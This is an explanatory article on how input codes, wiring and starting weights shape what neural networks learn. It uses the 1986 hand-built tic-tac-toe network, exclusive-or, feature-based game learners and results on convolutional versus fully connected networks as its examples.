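# How built-in input representations shape what neural networks learn: tic-tac-toe and other evidence

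## What a network is given before it learns

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that turns one list of numbers into another. It learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections until its outputs come close to the answers in a set of training examples. Before training, a person must choose how to write each situation as numbers, which units to connect and what strengths to start from. Those choices affect how the network handles situations missing from the examples. Board games are convenient for studying this effect because a designer can describe the same position in many ways, such as a list of what stands on each square or a count of threats worked out in advance.

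An old joke from the MIT AI Lab is about what a network is given before it learns. Danny Hillis wrote it as one of a set of mock Zen stories about the lab's programmers. Gerald Sussman, still a novice, is using a PDP-6 computer to train a randomly wired neural net to play tic-tac-toe. Marvin Minsky asks why the wiring is random, and Sussman says the net should have no preconceptions of how to play. Minsky shuts his eyes. Sussman asks why, and Minsky answers, "So that the room will be empty."

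Something close to this seems to have happened. In *Hackers*, first published in 1984, Levy (2010) describes Sussman arriving at MIT as a cocky seventeen-year-old and discussing a program with Minsky. Sussman mentioned a "randomizing technique" meant to keep the machine free of preconceived notions. Minsky replied that the machine had them anyway, and that Sussman just didn't know what they were. Levy doesn't mention tic-tac-toe, a neural net or closed eyes, so Hillis may have added them. Minsky had worked with random wiring himself. The learning machine he designed in the 1950s, built from vacuum tubes, was randomly wired, as Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*. His reply leaves open whether any learner could do without preconceptions, but it suggests that designers can usefully look for the ones their machines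 have.

### The game

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to describe completely. Two players, x and o, take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid. Here x always moves first, and whoever gets three marks in a line wins. The squares have numbers, row by row:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Tic-tac-toe has eight winning lines: the rows 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9, the columns 1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9, and the diagonals 1-5-9 and 3-5-7. The centre lies on four lines, each corner on three and each other square on two. Each square can hold x, o or nothing, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the grid, most of which cannot come up in play. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991), a dataset that researchers use to test learning programs, lists the 958 boards on which a game can end.

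The grid also has eight symmetries, four rotations and four reflections, counting the rotation that leaves it unchanged. A quarter-turn clockwise moves square 1 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 7 and 7 to 1. It also moves 2 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 to 2, and leaves the centre in place. None of these symmetries affects the rules, so the nine possible opening moves reduce to three (corner, side and centre). A person sees this at a glance, but for a network that receives one number per square, squares 1 and 3 are at first just two different inputs.

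### Units, weights and backpropagation

Each unit in a network has an activity, which is a number. The activities of the input units describe the situation, and those of the output units are the network's answer. Many networks also have layers of hidden units in between. Training determines the role of each hidden unit unless a designer assigns it. Every connection has a weight. To get a unit's activity, the program multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a squashing function. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, mostly uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a sum s, which keeps activities between 0 and 1.

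Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For one example, with target t and actual output o at each output unit, the chapter's measure is

E = ½ Σ (t − o)²

and the aim is to make the total over all examples small. Backpropagation (the chapter's own name for it is the generalized delta rule) does this by gradient descent: it works out how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill. The program first runs the example forward through the layers to get an output. It then computes an error signal for each output unit, passes error signals back layer by layer, and changes each weight by

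Δw = η × δ × a

where η is the learning rate, a constant that the experimenter picks, δ is the error signal of the unit at the receiving end of the connection, and a is the activity at the sending end. For a logistic output unit, δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o). A hidden unit has no target of its own. Its δ is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each times the connecting weight, and the whole times the hidden unit's own o(1 − o).

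Suppose an output unit has a value of 0.6 and a target of 1. The error term is then δ = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from an input unit that is fully on increases by 0.048, while the weight from an input unit at zero doesn't change. So the input code, the rule that turns a situation into numbers on the input units, determines which first-layer weights a given example can change.

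Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights because, if all the weights start out equal, hidden units with the same connections get identical error signals and stay identical. They also note in the chapter that any number of weights can stay fixed throughout training, since error signals still pass back through them. A designer can therefore build part of a network by hand and train the rest.

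### One extra input

The standard example of a simple task that a network without hidden units cannot perform is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that such a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and that whatever produces the input patterns sets their similarity before learning begins. In exclusive-or, the patterns that overlap least, both inputs off and both on, need the same output.

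A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output comes on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ ≥ 0. It must come on when either input is on alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the output also comes on when both inputs are on, when it should be off.

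Now add a third input that is on exactly when the first two are both on, and give the three inputs the weights 1, 1 and −2:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Added input: "both on" | Weighted sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Any threshold between 0 and 1 works. The hard part was adding the third column, which a person did before the network learned anything. With that column, a simple learning rule called the perceptron convergence procedure is guaranteed to find weights that solve the task.

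A hidden unit can take the place of the third input. In the chapter's hand-built version, both inputs feed a hidden unit with a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both are on, and it feeds the output with a weight of −2. Its effect on the output unit is the same as a third input's. When Rumelhart and colleagues let backpropagation find the weights, one run took 558 sweeps through the four patterns, and its hidden unit learned to detect "neither on", where a person would probably have supplied a detector for "both on". They ran the task hundreds of times and it failed twice, both times in a layout with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. So the network nearly always found a detector without being given one, though it took hundreds of sweeps. But exclusive-or has only four patterns, all of which were in the training set, so these runs don't show how the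 network would handle new cases.

### Two rules for the same boards

What a trained network does on inputs outside its training set is its generalisation. Take a learner that has to say whether x has won, and that has seen only the first four of these finished boards:

| Board | Squares with x | Squares with o | Has x won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 3 | yes |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | yes |
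| C | 1, 2, 9 | 3, 5, 7 | no |
| D | 1, 3, 8 | 4, 5, 6 | no |
| New | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | ? |

The rules "x has three in a line" and "x holds the centre" both fit boards A to D. On the new board, the line rule correctly gives yes and the centre rule gives no. Since the four boards don't favour either rule, a learner that prefers one must do so because of something else, which is called its inductive bias.

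The input code alone can make one rule easier to learn than another. If the code records only what stands on each square, one large weight on the input for "x on square 5" is enough for the centre rule, but the line rule depends on combinations of squares, which no single weight can detect. If the network also receives eight inputs, each showing whether x has filled a particular line, it can compute the line rule by adding them up.

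Pavel, Gluck and Henkle, in *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*, found that both people and networks could learn the same examples and still classify new cases differently. They used sixteen imaginary patients, each with or without each of four symptoms, and taught one of two diagnoses for eight of them. An exclusive-or of the last two symptoms fits those eight patients, but so do other rules that combine the first two symptoms with a third. Of 78 people, 39 learned the eight cases, and 15 of those 39 classified the remaining patients as the exclusive-or rule would. For networks, the researchers computed every solution instead of training a sample. The smallest network that could do the task had two hidden units and 18 different solutions, which classified the untaught patients in eight different ways. Only three of those ways also appeared among the people,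 about as many as expected by chance. Making the network as small as possible is a common recipe for good generalisation, but here it was far from enough to determine how the untaught patients would be classified. Pavel and colleagues suspected that the initial weights mattered, and in preliminary trials they found ones that steered a network towards a particular person's answers in many cases.

### Where a designer can build an abstraction in

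A built-in abstraction is any grouping of situations that someone settles before training starts. "Both on" is one, and so is "x has filled a line". A designer can put such a grouping into the input code, the wiring, the first weights, or the choice of training examples and targets. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, pulled several of these apart by training 430 networks of four common kinds on three tasks. (They also count the error measure and the training procedure as sources of bias.)

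A plain input code for tic-tac-toe would be a one-hot code with 27 units, three per square, where exactly one of each three is on to show x, o or blank. A richer code would add feature detectors, units that each respond to one meaningful pattern, such as two x's in a line whose third square is empty. The choice of code can affect how well a network learns. In one task, Bencomo and colleagues gave networks noisy values of the remainder when numbers below 100 are divided by some fixed number, and the networks had to fit the whole function. For the same functions, they presented the same numbers either as small pictures or as strings of eight binary digits. They tested LSTMs, networks that read their input as a sequence, with 20 sample values and ten training steps from random weights. The average squared error on odd divisors was 11.6 with pictures and 3.8 with binary digits.

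A network's wiring can group situations even when the input code does not. A hidden unit connected only to squares 3, 5 and 7 can become little other than a detector for that diagonal, and in a 1986 tic-tac-toe network the line detectors were assigned by hand. Weight sharing forces several connections to have the same weight, so what the network learns in one place applies in others. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, use it to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

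Sussman's random wiring doesn't remove this source of bias. Xie and colleagues generated networks for recognising photographs by drawing the connections at random, using several recipes. Three networks from one recipe scored 79.1, 79.1 and 79.0 per cent on the ImageNet benchmark, against 77.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a hand-designed network that uses a similar amount of computation. Accuracy varied little within a recipe but clearly between recipes, so the choice of recipe was itself a design decision. Every node in these networks was also a convolution, so weight sharing was built in regardless of how they were wired.

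Random initial weights are not neutral either. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how complicated the functions computed by untrained networks with random weights were. With the now common ReLU units, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise, virtually every network computed a smooth, simple function. With other kinds of unit, the functions became much more complicated as the networks got deeper or the weights got larger. The choice of unit therefore makes some functions far more likely than others before training begins.

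Starting weights can also carry quite specific knowledge. Bencomo and colleagues used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task of the same family with very little training. One family consisted of concepts such as "red and striped" over sixteen objects. Each network trained on five examples of a new concept. With random starting weights, networks reached 63.5 to 73.4 per cent accuracy after 200 steps, depending on their architecture and input code. With meta-learned weights, they reached 82.3 to 85.8 per cent after a single step. The meta-learned weights therefore raised accuracy and removed most of the difference due to architecture and input code. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint on what a network can do.

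That holds only for tasks close to the practice tasks. When the researchers had LSTMs practise on remainders for divisors from 1 to 20 and tested them on divisors from 21 to 40, the networks kept fitting curves like the ones they knew. This built-in abstraction was wrong for the new divisors. With binary input and all hundred values supplied, the error after one step was 112.8, three times the 37.6 of the same kind of network started from random weights.

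Meta-learned weights also depend on which practice tasks people chose. In a test on recognising unfamiliar handwritten characters, transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) scored 89.6 per cent after practice on thirty alphabets, but 55.4 per cent after practice on only the ancient ones. Convolutional networks fell only from 94.9 to 89.8 per cent, presumably because their architecture supplied some of what the narrower practice left out.

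Strictly speaking, the choice of training examples is not an inductive bias, because it changes the data, but a designer can still use it to build in a grouping. A designer who wants a tic-tac-toe network to respect the symmetries of the grid can train it on every board together with its seven rotated and reflected copies, transforming the target move in the same way, without changing the input code or the wiring. Targets also group situations. In the UCI dataset the target is "win for x", so a draw and a win for o have the same label, and a network that learns from it gets no signal to tell them apart.

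## The 1986 tic-tac-toe network and its hand-assigned line detectors

In 1986, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues built a tic-tac-toe network by hand, choosing every hidden unit's job and every weight themselves instead of training it. They described it in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter in the same book as the backpropagation chapter. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the book's name for computing with many simple units at once.) Because people chose all of the network's abstractions, one can list them, follow them through a position, and work out which moves they can and cannot produce.

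### Sixty-seven units

| Group | Units | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9 | one for each square the network could play |
| Friendly pieces | 9 | on where the network has a piece |
| Enemy pieces | 9 | on where the opponent has a piece |
| Line detectors | 40 | five types for each of the eight lines |

The 18 board units are a plain input code. They record what stands on each square, and a blank square is one where both of its units are off. The 40 detectors are the hidden units. Each looks at a single line and pushes the response units for that line's squares. The five types differ in the pattern that turns them on and in how hard they push:

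| Detector | Comes on when its line has | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Empty line | no pieces | weak |
| Friendly singleton | one or more friendly pieces, no enemy | weaker than a doublet's |
| Enemy singleton | one or more enemy pieces, no friendly | weaker than a doublet's |
| Enemy doublet | two enemy pieces, no friendly | very strong |
| Friendly doublet | two friendly pieces, no enemy | strongest |

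The ranking is a simple theory of how to play the game. A friendly doublet means the network can win at once, and an enemy doublet means it must block. Singletons more weakly favor extending the network's own lines and obstructing the opponent's. Rumelhart and colleagues call these influences urgencies, and each response unit adds up the urgencies from all the lines through its square.

A detector turns on when its total input exceeds its threshold. The chapter doesn't give threshold values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a friendly doublet detector receives +1 from each friendly piece on its line and −3 from each enemy piece, with a threshold of 1.5. Two friendly pieces and a blank give 2, so the detector turns on. One friendly piece gives 1, and two friendly pieces with an enemy piece on the third square give −1, so it stays off in both cases. Lowering the threshold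 to 0.5 makes a friendly singleton detector. An empty line detector receives −1 from every piece and has a threshold of −0.5, so it is on by default and any piece turns it off.

At the start of a game, only the detectors for empty lines are on. The centre lies on the most lines, so it gets the most support and the network usually opens there. This preference comes from the geometry of the lines and the decision to give the network units for lines, not from a rule about the centre.

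### Settling on a move

The networks in the backpropagation chapter mostly compute their answers in one forward pass. This one settles. The program holds the 18 board units at their values for the position, starts all the others at zero, and then updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. For an earlier example, a network that interprets an ambiguous drawing of a cube, Rumelhart and colleagues give this update rule, and they presumably used the same one here:

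- if the net input is positive, new activity = a + net × (1 − a)
- otherwise, new activity = a + net × a

Here a is the unit's current activity and net is the weighted sum of its inputs. A unit with an activity of 0.2 rises to 0.6 if its net input is 0.5 and drops to 0.1 if its net input is −0.5. The rule keeps activities between 0 and 1.

Two sets of negative connections limit the network to one legal move at a time. Each board unit strongly inhibits the response unit for the same square, which rules out occupied squares. The nine response units also inhibit one another, so as one becomes more active, it suppresses the others. The network plays the square whose response unit passes a set level of activity.

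Every connection has the same weight in both directions. The reason is a result that John Hopfield published in 1982: with symmetric weights and one update at a time, such a network always moves towards states that better satisfy the constraints in its weights. The chapter's measure of this is the goodness of fit,

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ inputᵢaᵢ

where the first sum runs over pairs of units and the second over inputs from outside. Two active units with a positive weight between them raise G, and two with a negative weight lower it. The network climbs until no single change helps, which may leave it on a local peak. Because the updates come in random order, a slightly weaker move sometimes wins the competition. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, this never happens when there is a win to take or a loss to block.

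### The published position

They show one position in detail. The network has the centre, the opponent has both upper corners, and it is the network's turn:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| enemy | 2 | enemy |
| 4 | friend | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Write z for the push of an empty line, f for a friendly singleton, e for an enemy singleton and D for an enemy doublet. Both diagonals hold pieces of both players, so none of their detectors comes on. The other six lines give the open squares this support:

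| Square | Lines that count | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | top row, middle column | D + e + f |
| 4 | middle row, left column | f + e |
| 6 | middle row, right column | f + e |
| 7 | bottom row, left column | z + e |
| 8 | bottom row, middle column | z + f |
| 9 | bottom row, right column | z + e |

A singleton detector responds to one or more pieces, so both enemy detectors for the top row turn on, and square 2 gets an e as well as a D.

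The published run records the activities after every 50 updates. By the second record, four detectors have begun to respond: those for the empty bottom row, the friendly singleton in the middle row, the enemy singleton in the left column and the enemy doublet in the top row. The detectors for the friendly singleton in the middle column and the enemy singletons in the top row and right column follow. Square 2's activity starts to rise, rises faster as the doublet detector strengthens, and finally passes the level for a move. This is the right move, and it also gives the network two in a row in the middle column, forcing the opponent to reply on 8.

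### What the network was for

Rumelhart and colleagues set the weights by hand, without any training, although they had a learning rule available. Other chapters in the same part of the book, *Psychological Processes*, describe networks that learn, and one ends with an example in which the generalized delta rule trains hidden units. The tic-tac-toe network was instead meant to show how a system that only settles into states could produce a train of thought.

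To do this, they built a second network to play the opponent, identical to the first except that the friendly and enemy board units were swapped. They fed each network's move into the other as part of its board, so the pair played a whole game with no outside opponent. They called this mental simulation. In the game they printed, the simulated opponent makes a mistake in reply to the opening, and the system wins.

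The detectors could explain both results. If the first network opens in the centre, as it usually does, the only replies that lose against good play are the four side squares. In the second network, a corner receives an input of 2z + e and a side square receives z + e, so the correct reply leads only by z, the weak input from one empty line. Because updates happen in random order, the second network will sometimes choose a side square.

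If the mistake is on square 2, the first network can then find a win. As long as e is larger than z, a corner next to the mistake, say square 1, gets the most support. Playing there threatens a win on square 9, so the opponent has to block it. Square 7 then lies on two friendly singletons and one enemy singleton, for a total of 2f + e, more than any other square. Playing there threatens wins on both 3 and 4, and the opponent can block only one. This is a fork, a move that makes two threats. The network has no detector for forks, but here adding up the support from singletons leads it to play one.

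The printed position and the printed game are the chapter's only evidence of how the network plays. The chapter includes no win-loss record and no list of positions where the network goes wrong. These two examples show that line detectors make sensible play possible, but not that training would find such detectors, because people supplied them.

### Two positions with opposite demands

Adding up singletons can also lead the network into a loss. The argument for this is not in the 1986 chapter, and it uses an idealised version of the network, which plays whichever open square has the largest summed input and ignores the random order of updates. Each type of detector has one weight, the same for all eight lines, in keeping with the way Rumelhart and colleagues describe the strengths by type. Consider two positions with the network to move:

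- Position A: enemies on 1 and 9, friend on 5.
- Position B: enemies on 5 and 9, friend on 1.

The same three squares are full in both, and the positions differ only in who holds 1 and who holds 5. Neither has an empty line or an open line with two matching pieces, so only f and e matter:

| Open squares | Support in A | Best result in A | Support in B | Best result in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | f + 2e | loss | f + 2e | draw |
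| 2, 4 | f + e | draw | f + e | loss |
| 6, 8 | f + e | draw | 2e | loss |

In A, the network loses if it plays corner 3 or corner 7. Playing 3 threatens 7, so the opponent must block there. The opponent then holds 1, 7 and 9 and threatens both 4 and 8, and the network can block only one. Playing 7 fails in the same way. If the network plays 2 instead, it threatens 8, so the opponent blocks there and threatens 7. The network blocks on 7 and threatens 3, the opponent blocks on 3 and threatens 6, and the network blocks on 6. The opponent takes the last square, and the game is drawn.

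In B, playing any side square is a mistake. If the network plays 2, it threatens to win on 3, but the opponent blocks there and threatens both 6 and 7. Square 4 loses in the mirror image. Playing 6 or 8 threatens nothing, so the opponent can fork immediately. After 6, for example, the opponent plays 7 and threatens 3 and 8. If the network plays corner 3, it threatens 2. The opponent blocks on 2 and threatens 8, the network blocks on 8, and the opponent can't force a win on the remaining lines.

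To draw position A, the network needs f + e to be larger than f + 2e, so e must be negative. To draw position B, it needs f + 2e to be larger than f + e, so e must be positive. If e is zero, the good and bad squares tie in both positions. Therefore, no single setting of the weights plays both correctly. Passing the sums through a squashing function doesn't help, because the largest sum stays the largest.

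Both positions can easily arise in play. If the opponent opens in a corner, the idealised network takes the centre, and the opponent can reach A by taking the corner opposite its first. If the opponent opens in the centre, the network takes a corner, and the opponent can reach B by taking the corner opposite the network's. Rumelhart and colleagues make e positive, so the network plays B correctly but loses from A.

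If someone trained f and e by gradient descent on both positions, examples like A would push e down and examples like B would push it up. Training would settle on a compromise that still got at least one of the positions wrong. A better learning rule or more games could not fix this, because no values of f and e get both positions right.

The good moves differ from the bad ones in where they force the opponent to reply. In A, playing a corner forces the opponent to take the opposite corner, creating a fork. In B, playing 3 forces a harmless reply at 2, while playing 2 forces a reply at 3 that creates a fork. The detectors describe only the current board and have no unit for the effect of a forced reply. In principle, the simulated opponent could supply this information by making the reply, after which the doublet detectors would show two threats. But the simulation Rumelhart and colleagues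 describe only runs forward, with no step in which the network takes back an imagined move that turned out badly.

### Different weights for different lines

The contradiction depends on treating all eight lines alike, and they are not alike. No rotation or reflection of the grid turns a diagonal into a row, or a middle row into an outer one. There are three kinds: the four side lines along the edges, the two middle lines (4-5-6 and 2-5-8) and the two diagonals. Let each kind have its own f and e. Position A then requires

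f(middle) > f(diagonal) + e(side)

and position B requires both

e(side) + e(diagonal) > e(middle) and f(side) + e(diagonal) > e(middle).

These are easy to satisfy together. Keep f = 1 and e = 2 everywhere, except that a friendly singleton on a middle line counts 4:

| Open squares | Support in A | Support in B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 6, 8 | 6 | 4 |

The largest sums now fall on the side squares in A and on the corners in B, as they should. One extra weight has removed the conflict without changing any of the 40 detectors.

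Playing out every possible reply by the opponent shows that the idealised network also never loses a whole game with the new setting, whether it moves first or second. Here an empty line counts 0.5, an enemy doublet 20 and a friendly doublet 100, so wins and blocks override everything else. The network can miss a win, however. If it opens in the centre and the opponent replies on square 2, it plays 4 (or 6, the mirror image), and the opponent must block on 6. Playing square 1 would now make two threats, but square 1 scores only 4 and square 3 scores 5, so the network plays 3 and the game ends in a draw. Raising the weight for a friendly singleton on side lines from 1 to 3 gives square 1 a total of 6, and the network wins. With this change, it still never loses.

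That check covers only games in which the idealised network chose all its own moves. In position A the right squares lead the wrong ones by only 6 to 5, so the real network, with its random updates, would sometimes choose a wrong square.

So the limit came from the detectors together with the rule that all lines share their weights. Sharing weights leaves the network less to learn, but here it also applies what the network learns about one line to lines where it is false. If the weights can differ by kind of line, the network has more to learn but can play both positions. Training might then find suitable weights, which it could not do while the wiring forced them to be equal.

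### Better features and a learner on top

A designer can also keep the simple weighted sum and improve its input features. Konen (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning for Board Games*, gives the extreme example of Nimm-3, a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three pieces from a pile, and whoever takes the last piece wins. The best strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four pieces. A network that receives the number of pieces would have to learn this rule, but an input that is on when the number left is divisible by four already gives the value of the position perfectly. Konen recommends always trying a simple weighted sum, which learns more robustly than a network with hidden units and often faster. It cannot compute complicated functions, but complex input features often make up for that.

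Konen and Bartz-Beielstein (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Games*, trained networks on inputs similar to the 1986 detectors. The networks had 15 hidden units and scored the position that each possible move would leave. The simplest line-based code had four inputs: for each player, the number of open lines with exactly one piece and the number with two. These counts are the same for a board and all its rotations and reflections. Unlike the 1986 detectors, they don't show where the lines are.

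A weighted sum of these counts also cannot choose correctly in both positions A and B. In A, the correct side move leaves the opponent with three open single-piece lines (enemy singles), while a losing corner move leaves two. In B, the correct corner leaves three, while the losing squares 2 and 4 leave four. The other three counts are equal for the moves being compared, so the weight on enemy singles would have to be positive in A and negative in B. Hidden units can solve this problem because the number of friendly singles differs between the two positions, but they cannot distinguish boards with identical counts.

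Konen and Bartz-Beielstein measured how common that problem was by checking which input patterns stood for positions with different results under perfect play. With the four counts, only 33 per cent of positions had a pattern shared solely by positions with the same result. They then trained 25 networks for each combination of input code and learning method. One method was temporal-difference learning, in which the network plays against itself and moves its score for each position towards its score for the next. The other was an evolution strategy, which varies the weights at random and builds on the versions that play best. To pass, a network had to draw with one perfect player, almost never lose to another, and beat a random player most of the time. The four counts failed this test with both learning methods.

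A second code added six inputs. Two counted "crosspoints", empty squares where at least two of a player's single-piece lines meet, so that the player could make a fork there. The other four recorded how many different directions each player's single-piece lines ran in. The share of positions with unmixed patterns rose to 74 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the networks passed after 9,000 games of temporal-difference learning, or after 6,000 games with the evolution strategy when a perfect player was the training opponent.

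The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fork squares, or crosspoints, which are the most obvious omission from the simpler counts. Konen and Bartz-Beielstein added them together with the direction counts. They also fed the direction counts into different inputs depending on who had just moved, so the second code included whose turn it was, which the four counts left out. Some of the improvement may have come from that extra information.

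Adding still more features slowed learning. A third code also recorded who held the centre and how many corners each player had, which raised the unmixed share to 95 per cent. But the networks needed 17,000 games with temporal-difference learning and 12,000 with the evolution strategy to reach the same pass rate, roughly twice as many as before. Konen and Bartz-Beielstein attribute this to the number of distinct input patterns that came up in play, which rose from 121 to 486.

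## How the input code steers gradient descent

People designed the line detectors of the 1986 network and the counts that Konen and Bartz-Beielstein fed to theirs. A network can also learn its own detectors by gradient descent, but the input code still affects which ones it learns, because the code determines which weights each training board can change. The code also affects how many boards the network must train on before it can handle new ones.

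### Inputs that are never on

Backpropagation changes a weight by η × δ × a, so when an input is off (a = 0), the weights from it don't change, however wrong the answer is.

A network trained to detect whether x has won might have 18 inputs, two per square, for "x here" and "o here". Both are off when the square is empty. If square 9, a corner, is empty on every training board, its two inputs are always off, so their weights keep their random starting values. When a later board has x on 9, each hidden unit's sum shifts by the random weight from the "x here" input, and the later layers pass this noise on to the output. If those weights had started at zero, the output would be the same as if the square were empty. In both cases the network has learned nothing about square 9, even if it has learned a lot about the other three corners.

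A one-hot code with a third input for "empty" behaves differently because the input for "9 empty" is on for every training board. Its weights change by η × δ each time, as the biases do, so it acts as a second bias. Suppose training has produced a hidden unit that comes on only when x holds both 4 and 5, with a weight of 2 from each. The unit needs a constant of about −3 to stay off when x holds only one of them. If the bias and the weight for "9 empty" both started near zero, each now supplies about −1.5. When x takes square 9, the "empty" input turns off, leaving a constant of only about −1.5, so x on square 4 alone is enough to turn the unit on. The network reacts to the new piece, but in a way that has nothing to do with what square 9 means in the game.

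Shared line detectors avoid the problem. Three lines pass through square 9: the side lines 3-6-9 and 7-8-9 and the diagonal 1-5-9. If all lines share their weights, what the network learns about 1-2-3 also applies to 7-8-9. Positions A and B showed that side lines, middle lines and diagonals need separate weights, but sharing within each kind is enough, because every line through 9 has another line of its kind that doesn't include 9. Training on rotated copies of every board would also help, because rotation moves pieces from the other corners onto 9.

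Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) give an extreme case in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* Each example has d inputs, all zero except one, which is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sign of that input. A person would probably guess the rule after a few examples. Li and colleagues show that a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit of the first hidden layer, will be wrong at least a quarter of the time if it starts from random weights with a normal (bell-curve) distribution and learns by ordinary gradient descent from fewer than d/2 examples. At least half of new cases use an input that was zero in all the training examples. The weights from that input are still random and as likely to be positive as negative, so the network gets half of those cases wrong. The same effect occurs outside games, in experiments on identity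 rules.

### A scrambled board is just as easy

Now swap the contents of squares 3 and 4 on every board. A win on 1-2-3 shows up as x on 1, 2 and 4, and a win on 3-5-7 shows up as x on 4, 5 and 7. A person would find the scrambled game much harder to learn. A fully connected network whose first-layer weights all come independently from the same distribution learns it exactly as well as the real one, provided the training and test boards have the same scramble. The proof takes a few steps:

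1. Train one network on the real boards. Give a second network the same starting weights, except that the weights from squares 3 and 4 trade places, and train it on the scrambled boards.
2. On the first board, every hidden unit in the second network adds up the same products as its twin in the first, only in a different order. The outputs, the errors and the error signals δ are therefore the same.
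3. Each weight changes by η × δ × a, and all three factors match those of its twin. After the change, the two sets of weights still differ only by the swap.
4. The same holds for every later step, so after training the second network gives the same answer to each scrambled test board as the first gives to the real one.
5. The swapped starting weights were just as likely to come up as the original ones. Over many random starts, the two games therefore produce the same range of results.

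The argument holds whichever squares trade places. Nine squares can be rearranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, and only the grid's eight symmetries preserve its set of eight lines. So before training, nothing in the network distinguishes the real lines from 45,359 other sets of eight. With two inputs per square, the argument also covers scrambles that mix x-inputs with o-inputs, so the wiring doesn't even encode that "x on 5" and "o on 5" are about the same square.

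This holds for training but not for a single trained network. A network trained on real boards will usually do badly on scrambled ones, and it won't automatically treat a board and its mirror image alike.

The argument fails at step 1 for a convolutional network. Such a network applies one small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of neighbouring squares, so it has no separate weights for squares 3 and 4 that could be swapped. A two-by-two filter covers squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 together, but after the squares are swapped, the same patch would contain 1, 2, 3 and 5. No single set of shared weights can compensate for this change at every patch.

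The scrambling argument also shows how a network can fail on particular boards. Suppose squares 6 and 9 are both empty on every training board. Then compare two new boards:

| Squares with x | Squares with o | Has x won? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | yes |
| 4, 5, 9 | 1, 2 | no |

Swapping squares 6 and 9 turns one board into the other and leaves every training board unchanged, so by the argument above, the network is equally likely to answer "yes" to either board. If that probability is p, the network is right about the winning board with probability p and about the other with probability 1 − p, so its expected accuracy across the two is one half. Adding more training boards with those two squares empty cannot improve this.

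A feature helps the network apply what it learned to a new case only if that feature was also active in the training cases. A single input that counts completed lines would therefore help here, because wins on other lines activate it during training. Eight separate inputs, one for each completed line, would not, because square 6 is always empty in training, so nobody can complete 4-5-6 and the input for that line is never active.

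### What the indifference costs

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, since training could in principle set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal. The two differ in how many examples they need to learn it. Li and colleagues studied this difference on a task like the one with squares 6 and 9. Each input is a ring of d pixels, all dark except two, and the learner has to say whether the two bright pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. Any learner that is unaffected by scrambling needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. The proof again uses a swap that leaves the training patterns unchanged and turns a new pattern into one of the other kind.

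A convolutional network needs about log₂(1/p) + 2 examples to make no errors, where p is the accepted chance of failure. On a ring of 1,000 pixels, the indifferent learner needs at least 100 examples to reach 75 per cent accuracy, while the convolutional network needs nine for a 99 per cent chance of making no errors. Nine would also be enough on a ring of a million pixels. The shared filter responds to a pair of pixels in the same way anywhere on the ring, so the training examples mainly have to include both kinds of pair. The figure for the convolutional network assumes that training finds weights that fit all the examples.

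The disadvantage is larger for fully connected networks that start from normally distributed weights and learn by ordinary gradient descent. Rotating the input space, which replaces each input with a weighted mixture of all of them, does not affect how well these networks learn. In one of the paper's tasks, the inputs are normally distributed random numbers, and the network has to determine whether the squares of the first half add up to more than those of the second half. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs, while a small convolutional network needs a fixed number. This is because a learner unaffected by rotations has to be able to learn every rotated version of the task equally well, and there are d(d − 1)/2 independent ways to rotate d inputs.

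Li and colleagues give exact figures for a related task, in which the learner must estimate a weighted sum of the squares of 100 such inputs and reduce its average squared error to a tenth of what it would get by always answering zero. A rotation-indifferent learner needs at least 4,634 examples, while a convolutional one needs at most 100.

They also ran the comparison of squares on colour photographs, which the network had to classify by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks with ten channels per hidden layer consistently outperformed fully connected networks with as many as 10,000 units per hidden layer.

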